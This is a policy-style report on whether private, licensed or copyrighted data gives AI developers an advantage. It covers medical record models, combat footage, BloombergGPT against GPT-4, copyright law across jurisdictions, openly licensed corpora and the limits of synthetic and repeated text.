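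Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that allies would be able to train models on the country's combat data. In March he announced a platform for training on labelled images without direct access to the sensitive databases. Keeping the data on Ukrainian systems lets the government decide who trains on it, but each partner keeps the model it trains. Neither Ukraine nor its partners appear to have published a comparison of models trained with and without the data.

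Other armies can't easily produce similar footage, because exercises and simulations don't include an enemy who is trying to hide, jam radio links and shoot down the drone. Russia is the exception, since its drones film the same war from the other side, and it could share its recordings with China. The footage also becomes outdated quickly, because both armies keep changing their drones, camouflage and jamming. A model trained on the battles of 2023 may do badly against the equipment of 2026, so a partner needs new recordings as well as the archive to keep its models useful.

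## Patient records and a private financial archive

Laws and contracts keep patient records off the web, and a model can learn from these records much as it learns from text. Developers have trained models on the records of tens of millions of people in the United States and England. The American models predict illness fairly well, but tests across countries suggest that one country's records can often replace another's. Bloomberg's financial archive helped the company's 2023 language model beat models trained with roughly similar compute, but OpenAI's general model GPT-4 soon did better on most of the same tests.

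### Turning a medical history into a sequence

A hospital's computers store a patient's history as dated events, such as visits, diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. To train a model on them, a developer replaces each event with one or more tokens from a fixed vocabulary and puts the tokens in chronological order. The model then learns to predict the next token, as a language model does with words.

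*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes how Comet, a family of models from the American health-software company Epic Systems, represents patient records as tokens. Comet's vocabulary has 7,105 tokens. A history starts with the patient's sex, race and age group. Each visit opens with tokens for its type and the hospital department. A diagnosis takes up to three tokens, which run from the general category of disease to the details. A blood test takes two, one for the test and one for which tenth of all results the value falls in. Other tokens mark the time between events, from a few minutes to six months. Comet leaves out doctors' notes and scans.

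Comet estimates a patient's risk of an event by generating many possible futures for that patient and counting how many include the event. If 9 of 60 simulated futures include a heart attack within two years, the estimated risk is 15%.

Delphi-2M, a much smaller model, calculates risks directly. As Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, explain, it gives every possible event i a daily rate λ_i for each person. The probability that the next event is disease j is that disease's share of the total rate:

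P(next event is j) = λ_j / Σ λ_i

If the rate stays constant, the probability that the disease occurs within a year is:

P(j within a year) = 1 − exp(−365.25 λ_j)

A rate of 0.0001 a day, for example, gives a yearly risk of about 3.6%. Risks change with age even in people who never see a doctor, so the researchers added "no event" tokens to each history about once every five years to let the model update its rates.

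The table compares these models with Foresight, a model trained on English health records.

| Model | Patients in the dataset | Events | Parameters | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (largest version) | 118 million | 115 billion | 1 billion | 0.770 for hospital readmission |
| Foresight | 57 million | Over 10 billion | Not published | None published |
| Delphi-2M | 402,799 | First diagnosis of each disease only | 2.2 million | 0.76 on average across diseases |

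The scores in the table are AUC (area under the curve) values. An AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that Comet is better than Delphi-2M.

### Epic's records and what Comet gained from them

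Epic's archive, Cosmos, combines the records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, mostly in the United States but also in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. Only health systems that contribute records can use it. For Comet, Epic used only the records of adults with regular visits between 2012 and April 2025.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against models trained separately for each one. The largest Comet matched or beat these models on most tasks without any task-specific training. It scored 0.770 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. It was also better at predicting most complications of diabetes, but worse on every diagnosis tested in patients treated for high cholesterol. For six diseases that patients had not had before, it beat the specialised models on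 only one by AUC, but on all six by a measure better suited to rare events.

These comparisons reveal little about the advantage of owning Cosmos, because the specialised models were trained on the same archive, using up to five million patient histories per task. They mainly show that a general model of medical events can replace many separate ones. A developer outside Epic would want to know how Comet compares with a similar model trained on another country's records, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

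### More records at the same compute

Waxler's team did study how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training tokens. They trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters at four compute budgets, found the best model at each, and fitted two rules:

N = A × C^0.520

D = B × C^0.512

N is the best number of parameters, D is the best number of training tokens, C is the compute, and A and B are constants. With ten times the compute, the number of parameters and the number of tokens should each grow by a factor of about 3.3. This is close to the equal-proportion rule for text, but the models need about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for text.

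Medical models therefore use up records quickly. The largest Comet trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, but its training set had only about 136 billion, so it repeated the records about 12 times. Avoiding repetition would have taken the histories of some 1.3 billion adults. Fresh records would probably have helped somewhat, since language models gain less from repeated text, but the experiment can't show how much because it varied the number of training tokens without varying the number of patients they came from.

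Shmatko and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and found that Delphi improved with more data. Larger models helped only up to a limit that depended on the amount of data. With about 400,000 people, the best models had only around 2 million parameters. Using more compute to train a larger model would not have made up for having fewer patients.

A larger model may have a lower training loss without making better predictions. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) describes models with 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, trained on the insurance claims of 2.3 million patients. The loss kept falling as the models grew, but the best size for predicting diseases and prescriptions depended on the task. But on nearly every task, Comet's scores improved as its loss fell, perhaps because Epic had about 50 times as many patients.

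A treaty limit on frontier training would hardly constrain medical models of this size. The largest Comet took about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the compute Bloomberg used for its language model. Two states under such a limit could both train a model like Comet, so the difference between their models would come from their patient records and their skill in using those records.

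### Foresight and the dispute over permission

England's patient records are unusually complete because nearly everyone uses the National Health Service (NHS). Researchers at University College London and King's College London used them to train an AI model called Foresight. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covers hospital admissions, vaccinations and other events from November 2018 to December 2023, with names and other identifying details removed. The project team's poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives somewhat different totals of 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

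The project grew out of a smaller model that Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues presented in *Foresight* (2024). The review *Clinical insights* describes that version as a system based on GPT-2 that used the records of more than 800,000 patients from three hospitals and turned doctors' notes into coded events. Ball reported in the Observer that the national version started from Llama 2, Meta's freely available language model (*NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, 2025).

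Both the records and the trained model have to stay inside a secure NHS computing environment. The project team said getting large-scale computing and records in the same place had been a bottleneck. Amazon and the software company Databricks helped set up the environment's first cluster of multiple graphics chips, without getting access to the data or the model. So a state with plenty of chips may be unable to train on its records until it has chips where the records are held.

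NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after complaints from family doctors (GPs). Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that the researchers were training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid-19 research. The committee asked NHS England to stop and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. RCGP (2025) warned that patients would lose trust if anyone used their data beyond what they had permitted.

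NHS England answered that a data-sharing agreement covered the work, that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed the agreement, and that nobody could reach the data from outside the secure environment. It agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. The project page still described Foresight as paused when NHS England last edited it in July 2025.

The pause also makes Foresight hard to evaluate. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, criticises a preprint that the team published in 2026 for containing no results from the model. According to medConfidential, before the pause the team hadn't asked for any results to be checked for release. The group also asks what earlier claims of success were based on. Foresight is therefore good evidence that a state can struggle to use an archive that it alone holds,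 but it hasn't yet shown that the archive makes a better model.

NHS England calls the dataset "broad but shallow" and wants to add notes, blood tests and scans. Its breadth could still matter for rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in a million would appear about 57 times in the English data and probably not at all in Delphi-2M's training set.

### Testing a British model on Danish patients

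Delphi-2M was trained on records from UK Biobank, a research project whose half a million volunteers agreed to share their health data. Its developers then used it, without further training, to predict new diagnoses for 1.93 million Danes. They gave it each person's history up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and checked the predictions against diagnoses made in 2017.

Delphi-2M scored an average AUC of 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in the corresponding British test. Part of this small gap may arise because the Danish registers don't record smoking, drinking or body weight, which the model normally uses. The model mostly predicted the same diseases well in both countries. Its headline score of 0.76 comes from an easier test, in which the next diagnosis may follow closely on the last.

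To prepare the Danish records, the researchers converted diagnoses from before 1995 into the newer international codes, kept only the first diagnosis of each disease, and removed codes that did not appear in the British data. This was possible because both countries use the same international system for classifying diseases.

Delphi-2M also learned some patterns that come from British record-keeping. UK Biobank combines hospital files, GP files and patients' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. The model predicted diseases recorded only in hospital about ten times as often for people who already had other hospital records. Some of that difference reflects worse health, but some results from which files UK Biobank had for each person. The volunteers are also richer and more often white than the British population.

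The British model works almost as well in Denmark as in Britain, so Danish records are not necessary for a useful model. The test doesn't show whether they would produce a better one. Denmark's registers cover nearly five times as many people as Delphi-2M's training set, and a model trained on them might have scored above 0.69. Britain and Denmark also have similar populations and public health systems, so transfer between them should be fairly easy.

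*Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) tests a harder case by applying models trained on Taiwan's national insurance records to American patients. With only a few American examples to learn from, the models predicted new cases of heart attack, pancreatic cancer, lupus and high blood pressure well, but they predicted intensive care admissions and hospital readmissions less well. The paper suggests this is because diseases develop similarly in both places, while admissions depend more on local practice and available beds, though its experiments don't isolate the cause.

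Records from elsewhere can even be more useful than local ones. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compares a new model pretrained elsewhere with an older one of similar size pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. The new model was better at predicting new diagnoses for Stanford patients with nearly every number of local examples tested, though its newer design may account for some of the lead.

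Keeping patient records secret would therefore give a state only a limited advantage in predicting common diseases. A rival can use its own hospitals' records, or adapt a foreign model if it can get one. Local records remain important for managing hospitals, but a rival rarely needs to manage another country's hospitals. Researchers in Germany and Denmark helped develop Delphi-2M, so British data had already benefited developers abroad.

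Artificial records could spread the benefit further. Shmatko and colleagues trained a new version of Delphi-2M entirely on patient histories generated by the original. It scored 0.74 on real patients, against the original's 0.76. Anyone who obtains the model can therefore generate training data that retains most of what the model learned from the original records.

None of these studies tested whether patient records make a general language model better at reasoning or science. Coded medical histories suit a particular kind of prediction, as police video suits face recognition. Doctors' notes might help a language model more, but Comet and Delphi-2M didn't use them.

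### Bloomberg's archive and GPT-4

Bloomberg sells financial news and data, which it has collected for decades. In March 2023 it presented BloombergGPT, a language model with 50.6 billion parameters. The paper *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of 709 billion tokens, of which 51% was financial text and the rest came from public datasets.

Only about 6% of the corpus was private, even counting all the news as closed. Bloomberg's own articles and analyses made up 0.7%, or about five billion tokens, and news from other publishers, some of which Bloomberg had to license, made up 5.3%. Web pages about finance made up 42%, and a rival could have crawled most of them. Company filings and press releases, which are also public, made up another 3%. Bloomberg's main advantage may have been its skill in finding and cleaning financial documents.

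BloombergGPT was nevertheless good at finance for its time. It averaged 62.5 on five public finance tests, compared with 54.4 for BLOOM, an open model trained with 2.24 times as much compute. BLOOM's compute is not quite comparable, because only about a third of its training text was in English. OPT, trained with about 0.7 times BloombergGPT's compute, averaged 53.0.

BloombergGPT's lead was larger on five of Bloomberg's own sentiment tests, which measure how well a model can tell whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country. It averaged 62.5, and the next best model, OPT, averaged 35.8. These tests come closest to showing the value of the private archive, but the archive probably contained the test texts without their labels, which may have raised BloombergGPT's scores. BLOOM did slightly better than BloombergGPT on Bloomberg's tests of finding the names of people, places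 and organisations.

Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) ran GPT-4 on the public tests and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores.

| Test | BLOOM | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 53 | 75 | 88 |
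| Classifying headlines about gold | 77 | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56 | 61 | 57 |
| Calculations from earnings reports | 36 | 43 | 76 |

GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five tests, all except finding names. Its leads were widest on news sentiment and on the calculations, which require several steps of reasoning over tables. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain the results. Unlike BloombergGPT, GPT-4 had also been trained on people's ratings of answers, and it may have seen some of the public test questions during training.

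Compute was far from equal in this case, so it doesn't prove that private data is unimportant, although people often cite it as proof. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but it was almost certainly much larger than Bloomberg's 2.36 × 10^23 operations. The comparison shows that a developer with enough compute can beat one with a specialised archive, but under a cap OpenAI could not have used so much more compute than Bloomberg. The comparisons with BLOOM and OPT, whose compute was closer to Bloomberg's, suggest that financial text helps when compute is similar. They don't show how much the private 6% contributed, because Bloomberg didn't publish a version trained without it.

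On some narrow tests, smaller models trained on a few thousand well-chosen, labelled examples beat both large models, despite Bloomberg's archive and OpenAI's compute. BERT, an old and much smaller language model, scored 95 on the gold headlines after training on examples of that task. A simple statistical model trained on similar financial agreements scored 83 at finding names.

### Company data since BloombergGPT

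Companies now usually start with an open-weight general model and train it further, which takes far less compute than training BloombergGPT did. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (September 2026) describes a large company that did this using requests from its own staff and software. Six months after launch, the model was handling 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications, half the traffic on the company's platform.

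The developers also trained a version with the same method but no internal data. It scored close to the deployed model on public benchmarks, and they concluded that the gains came from the training method rather than the private data. This is a fairer test than the comparison with GPT-4, since both versions used the same training method. But public benchmarks contain none of the company's own procedures or product names, so they are unlikely to measure what internal data helps with most. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) similarly relies on public and synthetic data, with business workflows rebuilt as training tasks.

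Private documents matter more when they are the only source of an answer. *Wnuan* (2026) describes a model trained on a company's internal policies and technical standards so that it can answer questions about them without looking up the documents. The developers had to mix in general training data to preserve the model's other abilities, and a final stage of reinforcement learning made it somewhat worse at following instructions.

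Looking up the documents avoids these problems. In *TILES*, Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026) gave five frontier models 42 tasks from projects to overhaul companies' business software, with and without the customer's documents. Access to the documents raised accuracy by 28.9 points on average. The gain was 64.3 points on tasks whose answers existed only in the customer's systems, 18.1 on tasks that public knowledge could answer, and about zero on tasks where the question contained all the information needed. Access also cut the gap between the strongest and weakest model from 22 points to 8, so a company with good records loses little by using a weaker model for this kind of work. A rival would gain almost nothing from the same documents, because they describe another company's business.

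## Copyrighted and licensed text

Copyright protects most books, news articles and web pages, including much of the text in Common Crawl. A country that lets developers train on this text freely could give them material that developers elsewhere must buy or leave out. In late 2026, however, the legal differences between the main AI powers are smaller than the public argument suggests. In experiments, small models lost little general ability when their developers left out text from publishers who object to AI crawlers. The losses were larger when developers used only openly licensed text. They were also larger for facts that appear in few places.

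### OpenAI's warning about China

In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. The company asked the government to protect training on copyrighted works as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. It argued mainly that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data whatever American courts decided. If American companies lost fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also complained that the European Union's opt-out for rights holders made the supply of text unpredictable. Finally, it asked Washington to release more government data, especially if copyright rules became stricter.

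The same document states that China probably already has access to all the same data. If so, fair use only keeps America level with China. The argument also depends on the claims that models would be much worse without this text and that American companies couldn't buy it. OpenAI gave no measurements for either claim.

The News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, also submitted comments, according to Just Security. Rights holders generally reply that developers can pay for text as they pay for chips and electricity, and that existing licence deals prove a market exists. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for the same policies before DeepSeek, the Chinese lab they now cited as the reason, was widely known. The White House plan published in July 2025 left copyright out, though President Trump said at its launch that AI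 companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article they used.

### National rules in late 2026

| Place | Training on protected text without permission | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Often allowed as fair use | Courts decide case by case, and pirated copies are risky |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Commercial developers must respect opt-outs |
| Japan | Allowed, including for commercial use | The copying must not unreasonably harm the owner |
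| China | No explicit exception | Regulations require lawful sources, and courts have punished infringing outputs |

American judges weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) reviews three district court decisions from 2025 and finds no consistent approach among them. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, the judge found that training served a very different purpose from the books themselves and allowed it for books the company had acquired lawfully. In a similar case against Meta, another judge treated downloading pirated books and training on them as one use, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. That judge ruled for Meta but thought other authors might win by showing that AI-generated books reduce their sales.

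The third case concerned Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used material derived from Westlaw's summaries of legal points to develop a search tool for lawyers. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose. The developer of a general language model isn't obviously in the same position.

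Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, thinks it should worry companies facing copyright suits over generative AI (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court damaged fair use. The next big test is a group of combined copyright cases against OpenAI, which CCIA, a technology trade group, considers the most important opportunity yet to settle the question (*AI and Copyrights*, 2026).

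In July 2026, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. That is about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Anthropic was paying for pirated copies, although Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The court had already allowed Anthropic to train on printed books that it had bought and scanned. At $20 a copy, half a million books would cost about $10 million before scanning. A foreign developer could buy them too, though its own country's law would determine whether it could scan them.

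In the EU, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, and lets research organisations do so even if the owner has. Website owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. The Act's preamble extends this to training done elsewhere, so in principle American and Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by training at home, though European officials would find it hard to check. German courts have begun to define the limits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists a Hamburg ruling that the data-mining exception covers a non-profit group's image dataset, and another German ruling that a model contained song lyrics because it could reproduce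 them.

Japan's copyright exception, which Parliament broadened in 2018, does not let rights holders opt out. It allows companies as well as researchers to use a work for analysis rather than enjoyment. Japanese officials have suggested that it may not cover copying a database that its owner sells for analysis.

China's law is less permissive than OpenAI's argument implies. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. Chinese courts have also held AI platforms liable for images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero (cases listed by ChatGPT Is Eating the World). But these cases mainly concerned the systems' output, and judges have been more lenient about training. The National Data Administration's April 2026 draft would have widened fair use, which suggests officials also considered the existing law unclear.

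Tests of finished models give some idea of what Chinese developers use. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of various books researchers could recover from each model. They recovered 18.8% of *A People's History of the United States*, which is still in copyright, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 1.7% from an early DeepSeek model and 26.3% from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For *A Game of Thrones*, they recovered 39.4% from the Llama model and no more than 1.3% from either Chinese model. Models memorise text that appears often in their training data, and passages from popular books appear all over the web, so these figures don't show which developers trained on full copies, but they give no sign that Chinese developers had books that Meta lacked.

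### What licences cost

Developers also buy access to text, and *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) lists reported prices for several deals. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for users' posts. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis received about $10 million for material from more than 3,000 journals, and Wiley, also an academic publisher, received about $23 million for one-time access to published papers. These prices also reflect the legal risk that buyers avoid, so they're a poor measure of how much the text improves a model.

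Such sums might be too high for a university, but not for a state or a large company. The deals also don't appear to be exclusive, since Reddit has an agreement with OpenAI as well. Publishers also sell to foreign companies. The British publisher Taylor & Francis sold its material to Microsoft, and OpenAI has bought access to German and French newspapers. A publisher or its government could block a sale to a Chinese buyer, but the buyer could often find similar text elsewhere.

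### Training only on openly licensed text

If developers lost fair use entirely and bought no licences, they would have to rely on text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model trained on such text can be. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, patents, old books, Wikipedia, software and transcripts of YouTube videos. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, and excluded collections whose stated licences might not have come from the copyright owners. They also excluded text written by models trained on unlicensed data. Filtering reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens.

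"The Common Pile v0.1" describes Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for a trillion tokens on public domain and openly licensed text, with some sources repeated up to six times. The paper compares Comma with five models of the same size trained on a trillion tokens of mostly unlicensed text.

| Test | Comma | Range of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 48.6–54.5 |
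| Programming (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 11.1–27.6 |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 42.4 | 27.8–45.2 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 70.3–77.6 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.8 | 76.0–78.0 |

Comma ranks first because of its scores in programming, where much good material is openly licensed. Without the two programming tests, its average would be 58.9, about a point below four of the five other models. Its weakness on everyday situations is probably due to a shortage of personal blogs, hobby pages and sports writing, which people rarely publish under open licences. A second version, trained on the same mixture twice, averaged 57.4, compared with 51.6 to 58.8 for three models trained on the same number of tokens.

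The comparison somewhat favors Comma because the other models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text. In a smaller but fairer test, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on Comma's data averaged 40.8, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, averaged 43.7. The two were about equal on science and academic subjects, but FineWeb led by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA. Giving up unlicensed web text therefore lowered the average score by a small but measurable amount, even at the same compute.

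The disadvantage of using only openly licensed text would probably grow with larger compute budgets because that text would run short. By the 20-token rule, a run of 10^24 operations needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, four times the filtered collection, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 40 times the collection. Developers could filter less strictly and collect more text, since about half of the reliably dated material has appeared since 2020, but they would still have to repeat it heavily or find substitutes well before reaching frontier scale. OpenAI's warning is therefore most plausible if developers lose fair use completely and the compute limit is high.

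### Leaving out sites that object

An opt-out removes much less text. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured its effect using FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages from Common Crawl. They checked which websites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed every page from those sites, including pages collected before the block. This removed 8% of the tokens, with the largest losses in news, science and medicine. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full corpus and the other using the reduced corpus.

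Across ten general tests, the model trained without opted-out text averaged 42.8 and the model trained with it averaged 42.5. The difference is noise from one test of pronouns, without which the second model would be 0.3 points ahead. Removing text from another 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the tokens, gave an average of 42.6. Tests of political claims and of facts that change over time also showed no loss. But the model trained without opted-out text was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting statements altered to be misleading.

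Fan and colleagues suggest that when a publisher blocks crawlers, other sites fill the gap by republishing its articles or reporting the same facts. Documents sharing long passages with New York Times pages made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the reduced one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained after the newspaper's own site was removed.

Medicine was an exception. The researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded sites that had opted out, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens with or without the blocked medical sites. Adding the sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, adding the sites slightly lowered the PubMedQA score, so the evidence for a benefit is suggestive at best. Adding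 blocked news sites didn't improve answers to questions based on Reuters articles in either run.

These results apply to opt-outs as they stood in January 2025 and to small models, which can't store many rare facts, so a larger model might lose more. Opt-outs also affect developers unequally. Major websites were blocking the crawler of China's ByteDance as early as 2021, two years before they began to block OpenAI's. But these blocks rely on robots.txt, a request that crawlers can ignore.

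### Newspapers, fiction and little-known books

News seems to matter more in a small language. In the Norwegian study, de la Rosa and colleagues took the model they had trained without publishers' protected text and continued its training separately on nine parts of the national library's collection. Newspapers raised its average score across the Norwegian tasks by 6.37%, while non-fiction books raised it by only 3.22%, although the non-fiction collection was larger. Fiction lowered the average by 1.40% but made the model's writing more varied, which doesn't raise scores on most tests. Each version also had about 40 billion tokens more training than the original model, so the differences between versions are better evidence of the value of each kind of text than the gains over the original.

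Norwegian newspapers may have helped where English ones didn't because far fewer websites repeat their contents. A state with its own language could therefore gain something from controlling its press archive, mostly for work in that language. It would probably gain little if it started from a model like Mistral's. Even a state library depends on owners' consent. After seeing the results, some Norwegian rights holders demanded a new interpretation of their agreements, which stopped the team from releasing its original models. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained replacements, which performed about as well as the originals.

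Jia and Nagaraj tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on passages from 12,916 books. About half of the books were in Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer assembled for training language models. Jia and Nagaraj took up to 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage, and checked whether the models could supply it without being told the book's title.

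A simple comparison could mislead, since the books in Books3 may be better known. The economists therefore used the fact that the collection contains unusually many books from certain years, especially 2011 to 2020. For each year t they calculated:

Share_t = books in Books3 from year t / all books in Books3

They used this share as an instrumental variable, first predicting from it whether a given book was in the collection and then estimating how much a model's accuracy rose with that prediction. The method works only if, after accounting for popularity, the year of publication affects accuracy only through Books3. This is doubtful, because books from those years may also have more reviews and excerpts online, or more copies in other pirate libraries.

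The estimated gain was 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.3 for GPT-4o, or 23% and 21% of their average scores. It was 7% to 9% of the average for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model, and about zero for a small Llama model. The gain was larger for less popular books, presumably because fewer other pages discuss them.

*Cloze Encounters* presents these scores as a measure of performance, and *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* objects that they measure memory. A model's ability to supply a character's name reveals very little about whether it can summarise, reason or follow instructions, so the study is not evidence that pirated books make a model 20% better in general. It is still useful evidence about facts with few sources, since a model is more likely to know the contents of an obscure book if its developer had a copy.

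### Looking up text after training

Developers can often supply such facts through a search tool, like the one in Fang and colleagues' look-up experiments, instead of training the model on them. Models need a search tool for recent events anyway, because those events happened after training ended. With one, a model trained without last year's newspapers can still answer questions about current news.

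Developers also need permission to use articles through search. A publisher can put its articles behind a paywall or block search crawlers, and some licences cover displaying current articles as well as training on old ones. A government could press its publishers to refuse live access to foreign developers in order to disadvantage them. This would do the most harm where only one publisher has a reliable account, as with specialised market reports, and little where dozens of outlets cover the same event.

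## Synthetic text as a substitute for collected text

A developer who can't get a collection of text can train on model-generated text instead. Such synthetic text already makes up nearly half of some training corpora. It lets developers get more use out of a limited stock of real text, and generating it usually takes little compute compared with the training run. But a model can't supply measurements it was never given, so an archive of unpublished observations is much harder to replace than an archive of ordinary prose.

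### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study they updated in 2024, estimated how much text people have put on the public web. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average text on a page in Common Crawl, about 7,000 bytes or 1,750 tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put Common Crawl alone at 130 trillion. (The 240 trillion that Mohri and colleagues used is within the range of error.)

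Much of this text is useless for training, but developers can use the good pages more than once. Adjusting for both, Villalobos and colleagues estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past growth continued, the largest training runs would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

Developers who publish their figures are still far from that limit. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active per token. It was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, less than 3% of the effective stock. Under the 20-token rule, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and only a run of nearly 3 × 10^28 would need all 300 trillion. Two states under a tighter cap would therefore have enough public text, though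 they could still run short of high-quality text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives two examples in which strict filters left only 553 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens.

Hiring people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and posts are a larger source. Closed platforms such as Facebook together hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, and messaging services such as WhatsApp together hold about as many. But many companies control this text, and training on it would be a grave breach of privacy. A government that could compel its own platforms to share might pool some of it. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year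 and a half, and much of it is probably worse than ordinary web pages.

### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to stretch a corpus is to train on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to see how quickly repeated text loses its value, and fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. Four passes over a corpus are worth about 3.7 times its size in fresh text, so little is lost. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times its size, and the limit is about 16 times, however many passes are made. In one test, a model trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes ended with a loss only 0.5% higher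 than one trained on 178 billion tokens for a single pass. Qin and colleagues' ceiling is much lower, at about five times the corpus for their largest model.

Extra repetition can make a model worse, although the formula implies that it never does. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, models that were too large or were trained on the text too many times memorised it and became worse at predicting new text. The researchers fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each performed as well as the standard method would have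 with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised that figure to 5.17.

Ensembling also worked on a specialised collection. Kim and colleagues further trained eight copies of a three-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. A rival with a small part of a specialised archive could therefore make up for much of the missing data if it had compute to spare.

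Synthetic text might not substitute for collected text under a compute cap. By the 6ND rule, the five-model ensemble used more than 5,000 times the compute that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would assign to 200 million tokens.

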